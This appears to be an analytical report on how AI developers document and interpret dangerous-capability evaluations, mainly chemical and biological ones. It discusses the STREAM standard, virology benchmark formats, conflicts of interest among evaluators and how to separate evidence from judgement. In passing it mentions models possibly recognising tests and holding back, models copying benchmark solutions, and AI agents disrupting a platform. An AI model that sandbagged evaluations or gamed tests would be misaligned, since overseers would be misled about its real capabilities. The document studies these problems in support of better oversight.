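The developer could easily have avoided its zero for marking by admitting that nobody checked the marking model. That would have earned the half mark, and adding a brief reason would have earned the full mark. The admission is useful to readers, even if these marks seem too generous, because it lets them allow for marking errors. If the model had marked ten wrong answers as correct, for example, the true score would be 51%, only six points above the virologists' score.

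### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three because the reports were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models.

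For most of the tests, two of the three authors separately marked every criterion and wrote down their reasons. For Gemini, only one did so at first, for lack of time. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They then sent the marks to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections.

Reed and colleagues recorded the highest score that any test in any of the reports received on each criterion. By this measure, the three developers together met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. None met the other seven.

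No single test came close to this combined score. OpenAI did best on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, where it at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. For another test in the same report, it scored 8 of 22. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have improved their reports a good deal by copying each other. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory work. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert scores but no labelled intervals. The versions of the test were similar, so a low mark for one of these reports is weak evidence of how good the test was.

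Google's results looked much less worrying without expert scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from the published papers on the benchmarks. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google could have added most of this comparison with an hour's reading.

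No report gave an example question, fully described its elicitation methods, or said what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Without seeing an example, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which are very different abilities.

Developers have good reasons to keep most test questions secret, but Reed and colleagues point out that they can still publish one with the sensitive words blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024. That seems right for example questions, but it works less well for elicitation, where the method itself may be what an attacker or a competitor wants. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues suggest showing the details to an independent body.

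All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and they say that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marking decisions. They don't report in the main text of their paper how often the two graders' first marks agreed, although STREAM asks for this figure when people mark a test. I would therefore not rely on the difference between, say, 8 and 11 criteria. The finding that no report contained an example question is much more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading the reports.

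All three reports came out before STREAM, and the developers have since replaced the models, so the comparison can't show whether developers have adopted STREAM or how well Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 would score. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed over time, and they asked others to repeat the comparison on newer reports.

### One virology test in two formats

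According to STREAM, a developer that departs from a benchmark's usual method should disclose and explain the change. The Virology Capabilities Test shows how much this can matter.

In the easier format, the model sees a list of statements and picks the one that is correct. In the format that SecureBio recommends, several statements can be correct and the model must find them all. If a question has five statements, random guessing will get the easier version right one time in five and the harder one about one time in thirty. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

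OpenAI used the easier format in its report on o3. SecureBio later tested o3 and an older OpenAI model, o1, on the harder one.

| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Find all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

A reader of OpenAI's report would conclude that o3 was no better at virology troubleshooting than the model before it, but on the harder format o3 answered about a quarter more questions correctly than o1. These two findings suggest opposite conclusions about whether o3 needs stronger safeguards.

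Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached *saturation*, the point where better models stop getting better scores. They are probably right, but the numbers don't quite prove it, because the two versions had slightly different questions and different teams ran them.

SecureBio published its advice only after the o3 report, so it would also be unfair to blame OpenAI for ignoring it. OpenAI did say which format it had used, but readers needed another sentence saying that the format might be too easy to tell two strong models apart. OpenAI gave a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open questions.

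Reed and colleagues had the same problem. Their chart of Gemini's results compares the human experts' virology score on the harder format with Gemini's score on the easier one. They say so in a note, but the comparison still makes Gemini look better than it should. This is a good argument for STREAM's rule that a developer must give the baseline in its own report, because a reader who looks for the expert score elsewhere may well find one for a different version of the test.

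### Shorter cards, longer guidance

Under STREAM, a developer with ten tests might have to supply as many as 185 details, up to 18 for each test and five for the report as a whole, although it can state shared details such as the model version once. McCaslin and colleagues say that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Other researchers want something easier to fill in or read.

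*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and proposes a short card for each model. The card lists the languages and media the developer tested, each benchmark score with its metric and prompting, any safety results and any outside assessment. It is meant to be easy to write, read and find. The paper also proposes that developers name a team to answer challenges to published claims and state how long a reply will take. STREAM has no similar provision, though one would help a virologist who spots a mistake.

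They tried out the format by using public documents to fill in cards for three models. The safety section for OLMo 2, an open model, gave only a single average over six sets of questions, so readers could not tell whether a good result on one risk hid a bad one on another. The safety section for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was empty. A Google blog post mentioned an internal safety review but gave no findings.

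A card like this makes large gaps obvious within seconds. But it has no fields for who wrote the answer key or how long the human experts had, so it can't replace a full description of a weapons test. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and say its usefulness still needs testing. They suggest giving people a short and a long version and seeing which better helps them find the test conditions and spot unsupported claims. Somebody should run this test, because much of the argument about length rests on guesses about readers.

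In *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project with a similar name, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that checklists create too much work, make teams repeat that work and have mostly failed to catch on. They built a database that gathers published results automatically and shows readers what is missing. The database accepts incomplete records and gives no grades.

The tool offers two views of the same record. The default is a plain summary, with sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Researchers can switch to a view that lists the missing settings. The policy people the team interviewed liked having everything in one place, and one said that it saved a huge amount of time. This is encouraging, but the team interviewed only 12 people in all and was asking about its own tool.

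The database also gives a more recent picture of reporting, though for AI benchmarks in general rather than dangerous-capability tests. It holds about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none.

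The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for. I suspect the true figure is higher, because much of the documentation comes from cards that another program generates, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The authors probably wrote some of the missing information, but the database failed to collect it.

Automatic collection is also limited to what somebody has published, which matters more for this subject because the most important weapons tests are often private. It would not have found an example of Anthropic's 33 questions. A developer can at least learn from a checklist that readers want such an example.

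Staufer and colleagues proposed *Audit Cards* in 2025. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these cover the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' resources and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. SecureBio's four days with Astra would belong on such a card. STREAM has a criterion for how long the developer had to consider the results, but none for how long the testers had to produce them.

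*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the members agreed that evaluators should describe each test separately, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and put the main findings in words that non-specialists understand. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be or on which details evaluators should withhold.

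The network also left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", which is roughly the same as a threat model. STREAM makes this its first criterion. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the network was discussing all AI evaluations, including comparisons on public benchmarks unrelated to danger. A report used to decide whether a model could help build a weapon almost certainly needs a threat model.

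In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published longer guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic marking, and it goes further than STREAM on what happened before the final score. It says evaluators should record every setting they tried, including those they dropped, and why. They should also report any sign in the model's answers that it knew it was being tested, which none of STREAM's criteria mentions.

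The International Network's guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, using most of a test's questions to improve the prompts and keeping only 20% to 30% for the final score. That would have left the virology team with 20 to 30 of its 100 questions for scoring, so it was right to write separate practice questions. The guidance doesn't cover agent tests, red-teaming, uplift trials or the interpretation of results, so a developer could follow it fully and still publish a score without saying what it meant.

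A developer can avoid most of the conflict between length and readability by putting a page of plain findings first and a full description of each test after it. The two views in Evaluation Cards similarly draw on one record. Executives and journalists can stop after the first page, and virologists can read on.

The remaining conflict is over links. Dhar and colleagues keep their card short by linking to other documents, but STREAM gives no credit for anything behind a link. A link may be enough for a well-known public benchmark, but I think STREAM's rule is better for dangerous-capability tests, because developers often change these tests and the linked paper then describes something slightly different from what they ran.

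### Complete reports on worthless tests

A developer can fully describe a worthless test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests and risk assessment are badly flawed, and they write that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

The virology team could have scored very well on STREAM even if it had taken ten questions from an undergraduate textbook, never checked the answer key and used three colleagues as its expert baseline, as long as it reported all of this.

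So a high score does not show that a test is good. But the objection weakens the case for complete reporting less, because any virologist who read that report would see at once that the test was useless. To get full credit for describing the threat, the team would also have to explain why ten textbook questions are a suitable measure and admit their main limitations. Some teams might rather write a better test than publish that, though this is a guess that neither of the two STREAM papers tests.

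The objection is stronger when readers can't see the flaw in the description. STREAM marks only the tests that a developer includes, so leaving out a poorly documented test, or one with an alarming result, can raise the developer's average mark. Under one criterion, developers should also report other important evidence behind the conclusion, but an outsider can't know what that evidence is. Several other criteria apply only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that readers often can't tell when a developer has ignored one of these.

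A single score for completeness is also easy to misuse. If a company announced that its report got 95% on a safety-testing standard, many people would think the model was 95% safe. Reuel and colleagues avoid this problem by refusing to give grades, but this also removes the pressure that grades put on developers. It would be better to publish the mark for each criterion, along with a specialist's separate opinion on whether the test was any good.

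Finally, the developer may not know about the flaw. If a software fault cut off the model's longer answers, the virology score would be too low, and even an honest and complete summary would not mention the fault. The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts of what the model wrote, especially from failed runs, because such faults often don't show in average scores. Outside readers rarely get those transcripts.

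## How reliable the sources of evidence are

Readers also need to know how far they can trust the people and materials behind a test. The questions may contain mistakes, the answers may have been in the model's training data, or the firm that ran the test may be hoping for another contract. Intelligence analysts have similar problems with informants and a standard way of telling readers about these problems.

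### Source descriptors and summary statements

ICD 203 refers analysts to a companion directive, ICD 206, for the details. That directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, defines a *source descriptor* as a brief account of what makes a single source more or less credible. It can cover the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, whether anyone has validated it, and the chance that an opponent is hiding or faking the evidence ("denial and deception"). Analysts should put the descriptor in the main text, close to the claim it qualifies.

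In a *source summary statement*, analysts assess all of a report's sources together. They explain the sources' strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgements, which ones meaningfully support or contradict each other, and what specialist knowledge the analysts drew on. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but doesn't require them. It considers them more important when a report is complex or cites many sources, as any system card with dozens of tests does.

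Intelligence agencies remove all sourcing information from the public versions of their reports. An AI developer that published a source summary statement would be more open than the agencies, but it would also risk less, because naming a contractor who wrote biology questions rarely puts anyone in danger.

Most of the factors in a source descriptor translate easily into questions about an evaluation.

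| Factor | Question about the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Access | Who ran the test, and did they have a copy of the model without safeguards? |
| Motive and possible bias | Who paid, who chose the tester, and who could change the text? |
| Expertise | Who wrote the questions and the answer key? |
| Age | Which version of the model took the test? |
| Accuracy | Had the questions or answers leaked into the training data? |
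| Validation | Did anyone check the grader, whether a person or an AI model? |
| Denial and deception | Could the model have recognised the test and held back? |

The writer should also say whether each weakness probably makes the result too high or too low. A leaked answer key makes a model look more capable than it is, so it tends to cause false alarms. An overly strict grader makes the model look less capable and can cause false reassurance, which is usually worse than a false alarm in a report on weapons.

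### An invented statement

Suppose the developer in the virology example has gathered two more pieces of evidence and writes this:

> Three sources support our judgement that the model can troubleshoot as well as a working virologist. It scored 61% on our own test, where virologists averaged 45%, and 88% on a public virology benchmark, where experts averaged 60%. In a laboratory trial, novices with AI did better than novices without it.

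Then it adds a source summary statement:

> Our judgement rests mainly on our own test. Virologists at a contractor wrote its 100 questions, which have never been public. Two outside virologists checked 50 of the AI grader's marks and agreed with 46. We give the public benchmark very little weight, because its answers were online before we trained the model and the same contractor wrote both tests. We funded the laboratory trial, which a university ran using our previous model. Four of 15 novices succeeded with AI and three of 15 without it, so the trial neither supports nor contradicts our judgement. We have no good evidence on whether the model helps with hands-on work.

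Readers of the statement learn that one fairly good test shows the model can answer troubleshooting questions, and that nobody knows whether it helps with practical work. Someone who read only the first paragraph would think that three separate checks agreed and that AI already helps novices in the laboratory.

The developer would still need stronger safeguards, because its threshold is about troubleshooting. But a government adviser could no longer cite the trial as evidence that novices are getting better at growing viruses. The trial wouldn't show that they aren't, either, because with 15 people in each group it would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate.

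### A careful trial of old models

A real biology section might cite *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory trial with 153 participants. Researchers randomly gave 77 novices access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the models ran without their safety classifiers.

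The study's design is strong. The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants started, an independent statistician did the randomisation, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success after the experiment had ended, but they didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new limit to favour one side.

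The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, whereas the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

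Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

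The trial's age is a bigger problem. ODNI requires analysts to note when the information in a source is much older than the source. This paper appeared in February 2026, but its participants used models from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer that used them to reassure readers about a model from autumn 2026 would be assuming that a year of progress made little difference.

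A source descriptor should also include the funding. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers, was one of three funders and had a seat on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Staff at several AI companies helped with the design and operations. The paper declares no competing interests and says that funders had no authority over the design. Blind assessment makes it hard for a funder to influence the count of successes, but not the difficulty of the tasks, and tasks that almost nobody can finish tend to produce an inconclusive result. There is no sign that a funder influenced the difficulty here, and outside experts and forecasters also expected far more people to succeed.

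A developer could fit most of this into a few sentences:

> The randomised trial ran from June to August 2025, with 153 novices and blind assessment. The models tested were over a year older than ours. Only nine people completed the main tasks, so a substantial benefit remains possible. An association we belong to paid part of the cost.

### A popular test with broken tasks

SWE-bench Pro tests whether a model can make changes to real software projects. OpenAI uses measures of coding ability when it applies its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities, though SWE-bench Pro doesn't itself test dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark that was increasingly *contaminated*, meaning its tasks had leaked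 into training data.

In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The true number could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks that the filter didn't flag.

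Some tasks reject correct solutions, for example because the hidden tests check for a detail that was missing from the instructions. Others have such weak tests that an incomplete solution passes. A score can therefore be too low or too high, and a reader can't correct it by adding a fixed amount.

The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with this score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these passes may be due to weak tests and others to copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

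The benchmark still has some value. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% in eight months, an increase of about 417 tasks. Broken tasks can account for at most 249 of these, so models solved at least 168 more sound tasks, unless they copied the answers. This is evidence that models improved a lot, but not that they can do 80% of realistic coding work.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's figures are similar, at about 23% to 25%, excluding tasks whose main fault is weak tests.

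Both audits were possible because the tasks are public. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in a private test, so the developer needs to report who checked the questions and how many they rejected.

### When several results count as one

Suppose a test wrongly puts a harmless model above the danger threshold one time in five. If the errors of three such tests are independent, all three will be wrong once in 125 times. But if the errors all come from a shared answer key, all three will be wrong one time in five, and the extra tests add no evidence. Most real cases fall between these two.

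Results from one developer often share a cause of error. The same team usually writes the prompts and runs the software, so a fault that cuts off long answers would lower every score. Results from different developers can also have errors with the same cause. Every company that reports a score on SWE-bench Pro uses the same broken tasks, and a contractor that misunderstands what novices find difficult may build that misunderstanding into tests for several clients.

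Some overlaps are harder to notice. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, works at METR and co-wrote STREAM. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, first author of the paper on the Virology Capabilities Test, sat on the trial's committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions. The committee didn't know who was in which group, so this is no reason to doubt the trial. But a reader who sees three or four organisations named might think the evidence came from more separate groups than it did.

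ODNI tells analysts to cite the most original suitable source, which helps readers notice when several reports rely on one informant. Readers of AI reports also need to know when findings share a source. For example, Anthropic printed METR's summary in its system card for Opus 5.5, so anyone who treats the card and METR's own report as two findings counts METR's finding twice.

A different kind of evidence usually adds more than another test of the same kind. Hong and colleagues chose their AI models partly for high scores on virology and laboratory benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong, and another set of expert-written questions would probably not have revealed these problems.

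### Who pays the evaluator and who edits the report

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) said that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence". This is true even if the developer pays, because an outsider with its own questions and software is less likely to repeat the developer's mistakes. But readers also have to consider whether the evaluator needs the developer's business, because an evaluator with excellent methods may still soften a damaging result to keep a client.

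Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Large evaluators can have conflicts too. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's staff working inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

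Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damning evaluation could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. According to NPR, the two companies didn't mention this potential conflict in their press releases.

Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better than paying evaluators directly but doesn't exist yet. That is a fair reason to start with direct funding, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a business partner. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. They also shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, according to the summary in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend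 on Anthropic, but it still has an interest in Anthropic's success.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of the companies' employees. Critics also suspect a bias in the other direction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

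Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. He is probably right, since the field has only a few dozen organisations. That is a good reason to tolerate personal ties, but the report should still disclose them. Anka Reuel of Stanford pointed out that universities, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models.

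Developers can also influence what an evaluator publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October 2026. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The companies also choose who evaluates them, and pooled funding alone wouldn't change that.

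Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wants to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Under the agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October, METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This gives readers some warning when a company removes too much.

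A company can change a report's message without removing any facts. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident in which AI agents disrupted the Hugging Face platform. The researchers said their main conclusions remained intact. But many readers remember the emphasis better than the details, so an evaluator should disclose who edited the text as well as who paid for the work.

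Once readers know about a conflict of interest, they can allow for it. An evaluator that wants to keep a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, so bad news from it is more credible than equally well-supported reassurance. Ajeya Cotra of METR put some of that goodwill at risk when she disagreed with Anthropic about the pace of its research. But a reader who thinks METR's staff are inclined to see danger will give her view less weight.

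## Separating evidence from judgement

Good sources and careful tests don't help much if readers can't tell which sentences give the results and which give the developer's opinion of them. "The model scored 38% and would be of little use to a terrorist" combines a result with an opinion. Anyone with the transcripts could check the score, but the second claim depends on what the developer believes about terrorists. The third tradecraft standard in ICD 203 requires analysts to distinguish between the two.

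### Three kinds of statement

ODNI distinguishes between underlying information, assumptions and judgements. Underlying information, or *evidence*, is what analysts collect, such as an intercepted call or a model's answer to a test question. An *assumption* is something they take as true, without direct evidence, to support an argument. A *judgement* is a conclusion they draw from evidence, analysis and assumptions.

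Analysts don't have to list every assumption. They must state one when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and they should explain what happens to the judgement if it proves wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would make them change their minds. The developer in the virology example could write:

> We assume that skill with our harmless virus carries over to a dangerous one. If it does not, we have overestimated how much the model would help an attacker. We would reconsider if virologists told us that work with the dangerous virus usually fails for different reasons.

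A developer can find the linchpins by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether the conclusion still holds. In the invented source summary statement, outside virologists disagreed with four of the 50 marks they checked. If the AI grader made mistakes at that rate across the whole test, always in the model's favour, the true score would be 53% rather than 61%. That is still above the virologists' 45%, so the grader's accuracy isn't a linchpin. The quality of the elicitation is a linchpin, because better elicitation raised the score from 38% to 61%, from below the threshold to above it.

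### From a score to a risk

People who decide whether to release a model care about risk, but a test produces a score. A developer needs three steps to get from a score to a judgement about risk, and each step adds assumptions.

| Claim about | In the virology example | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model answered 61 of 100 questions correctly | The marks are right |
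| Capability | It can troubleshoot real experiments as well as a virologist | The questions resemble real failures, including failures with a dangerous virus |
| Help to an attacker | A biology graduate with no laboratory experience would get further with it than with the internet alone | The graduate asks the right questions, notices wrong answers and can carry out the advice |
| Risk | Releasing it makes an attack noticeably more likely | Some such people want to attack, can get the materials and can get past the safeguards |

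*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why it is hard to infer a model's capability from its test score. If a model answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, it will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But attackers' tasks don't come from a test set, so the model could do much better or worse on them. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the US standards agency's statistical guidance, also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from wider performance.

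It is just as easy to make mistakes when inferring how much a model helps people from what it can do. CSIS points out that the trial in which AI helped non-experts write a virus-recovery protocol was evidence about writing protocols, not about producing viruses. A developer who cited it as proof that novices can now make viruses would be overstating the result.

Each step in the chain of reasoning adds doubt. If a team is 80% sure that a model has a capability, 80% sure that the capability would help an attacker, and 80% sure that this help would raise the risk, it should be only about 51% sure that all three are true. If the team writes only "our tests show a serious risk", readers can't see these steps or how sure the team is of each one.

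A reassuring argument based on a bottleneck can be shorter, because the developer only has to show that one necessary step is missing. This is why developers give so much weight to a low score. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers can pick the wrong bottleneck. A model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats may still help in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models with different strengths to get past bottlenecks that neither could overcome alone.

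### "It scored below the experts, so it lacks the capability"

Many reassuring reports contain some version of this argument. With the numbers from the developer's first attempt at the virology test, and leaving chance aside, it has five premises:

1. The model answered 38 of 100 questions correctly. (Observed)
2. Twenty virologists averaged 45 on the same questions. (Observed)
3. No realistic attacker could get much better answers out of the model than the testers did. (Assumed)
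4. A model that does worse than virologists on these questions also does worse than them at troubleshooting real work with a dangerous virus. (Assumed)
5. A model that troubleshoots worse than a virologist does not have the dangerous capability. (Assumed)
6. Therefore, the model lacks the dangerous capability. (Judgement)

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but the third was false, as the later score of 61 showed. The two observed premises were true, so the developer could have published only accurate numbers and still reached the wrong conclusion.

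The fifth premise, which is easy to overlook, is true by definition if "the dangerous capability" just means the threshold in the developer's policy. But readers will probably take the phrase to mean the ability to help someone do harm, which makes the premise a substantive claim. The Frontier Model Forum says that expert performance can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, and states its assumption that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. That assumption could be wrong. If a novice alone could rescue 10% of failed experiments and the model could rescue 38%, the model would help the novice a great deal even though it is worse than a virologist.

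The argument also assumes that the virologists tried hard. If they didn't, the model is even further behind real expert performance, so the developer can address this assumption briefly.

### A paragraph and its rewrite

Suppose the developer had published this after its first attempt:

> Our model does not meaningfully help people grow viruses. It did poorly on laboratory troubleshooting, scoring just 38%, well short of expert performance. This confirms that practical skill remains a major barrier, and novices would gain little from the model.

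The only measurement here is 38%, and the words "struggled" and "just" already interpret it. The developer never tested practical skill, so the score can't confirm anything about it. A clearer version would be:

> The model answered 38 of our 100 troubleshooting questions correctly, answered 40 wrongly and refused 22. Twenty virologists averaged 45 correct answers. We tested only the version with safeguards, and we did not test practical skill. We assume that an attacker could not get many more correct answers from the model, and that a model is of little use to novices until it can troubleshoot as well as a virologist. On these assumptions, we judge that the model would not remove the main obstacle for a biology graduate without laboratory experience. If the assumption about attackers is wrong, the model may already match virologists, since it correctly answered 49% of the questions it attempted.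 We would withdraw our judgement if a copy without refusal training scored 45% or more.

The verb in each sentence shows what kind of statement it is, so the developer doesn't need to add labels. The new version describes the same test and results, but it is more than three times as long and much less reassuring. A manager who read it before release would probably ask why nobody had tested the copy without refusal training.

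Careful evaluators also mix evidence with judgement. In METR's summary on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one sentence beginning "We believe" combines a judgement that the model is a low-risk incremental improvement, a claim that nothing critical to risk had changed in its architecture or training incentives, and a measurement of how long a task it can complete. METR ran the measurement itself but presumably had to rely on OpenAI for much of what it knew about the training. The judgement also builds on METR's earlier conclusion that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. When evaluators reuse a past judgement like this, readers can easily mistake it for evidence.

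### Scores that rule a capability in or out

Some scores support a judgement much more strongly than others. A *rule-out* threshold is a score below which evaluators are highly confident that a model lacks a capability of concern, and a *rule-in* threshold is a score above which they are highly confident that the model has it. Under STREAM, a report must at least state whether a test could provide strong evidence either way. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and say whether the developer chose them before or after running the test. If the test plays no important part in the safety assessment, the developer can say so instead.

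McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates, who represent novices, score 60%. The developer treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because picking an answer from a list is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would have to test further. The developer also says its main doubt is that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers wouldn't need.

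A test can give strong evidence that a model lacks a capability but much weaker evidence that it has one. Suppose a model with expert-level skill would score below 60% only 2% of the time, and a model without it would do so 70% of the time. A score below 60% is then 35 times as likely from a model without the skill as from a model with it. A score of 60% or more is only about three times as likely from a model with the skill, because 30% of models without it also score that high.

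The developer should set the threshold beforehand because there are usually several defensible ones. If the model scores 63%, a developer that had committed to 60% must run more tests. A developer that hadn't committed could argue that the best undergraduates' score of 65% is a fairer comparison, or drop the questions on irrelevant techniques and find that the model's score falls to 58%. Either choice might be reasonable on its own, but a team with a launch date will tend to notice the ones that let it launch, which can happen even when its members are honest.

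A separate STREAM criterion applies the same idea to the overall conclusion. The developer must say what evidence would have significantly changed the conclusion and, for full credit, whether it registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a fictional developer lists five conditions, such as beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks or raising novices' results by at least 30 percentage points, and a model that meets three of them moves to a higher risk level. The developer gives this list to the British and American government institutes before running the tests. Developers may still change their interpretation if something unexpected comes up, as long as they disclose the change.

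A developer could register a bad threshold, for example by announcing in advance that any score below 90% rules out danger. But registration would let a virologist object to the threshold before the results came in, when the developer would find it harder to dismiss her as merely disliking them.

### What a failed test can show

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can establish *lower bounds* on a model's abilities but not *upper bounds*. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but if it fails, someone else might get it to succeed with better prompts, more training or better *scaffolding*, the software around a model that organises its work and gives it tools. No principled method exists for telling whether testers have got the most out of a model, so Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failure is not strong evidence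 of inability.

Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, it could exploit only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it could exploit 71% in one attempt and all of them in several. Treating the 5% as an upper bound would have badly underestimated the model.

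When elicitation is weak, a score below a rule-out threshold provides much less evidence that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a model with the capability normally has a 2% chance of scoring below a 60% threshold, but weak elicitation raises that chance to 20%. A score below 60% then favours absence of the capability by only 3.5 to one, instead of 35 to one.

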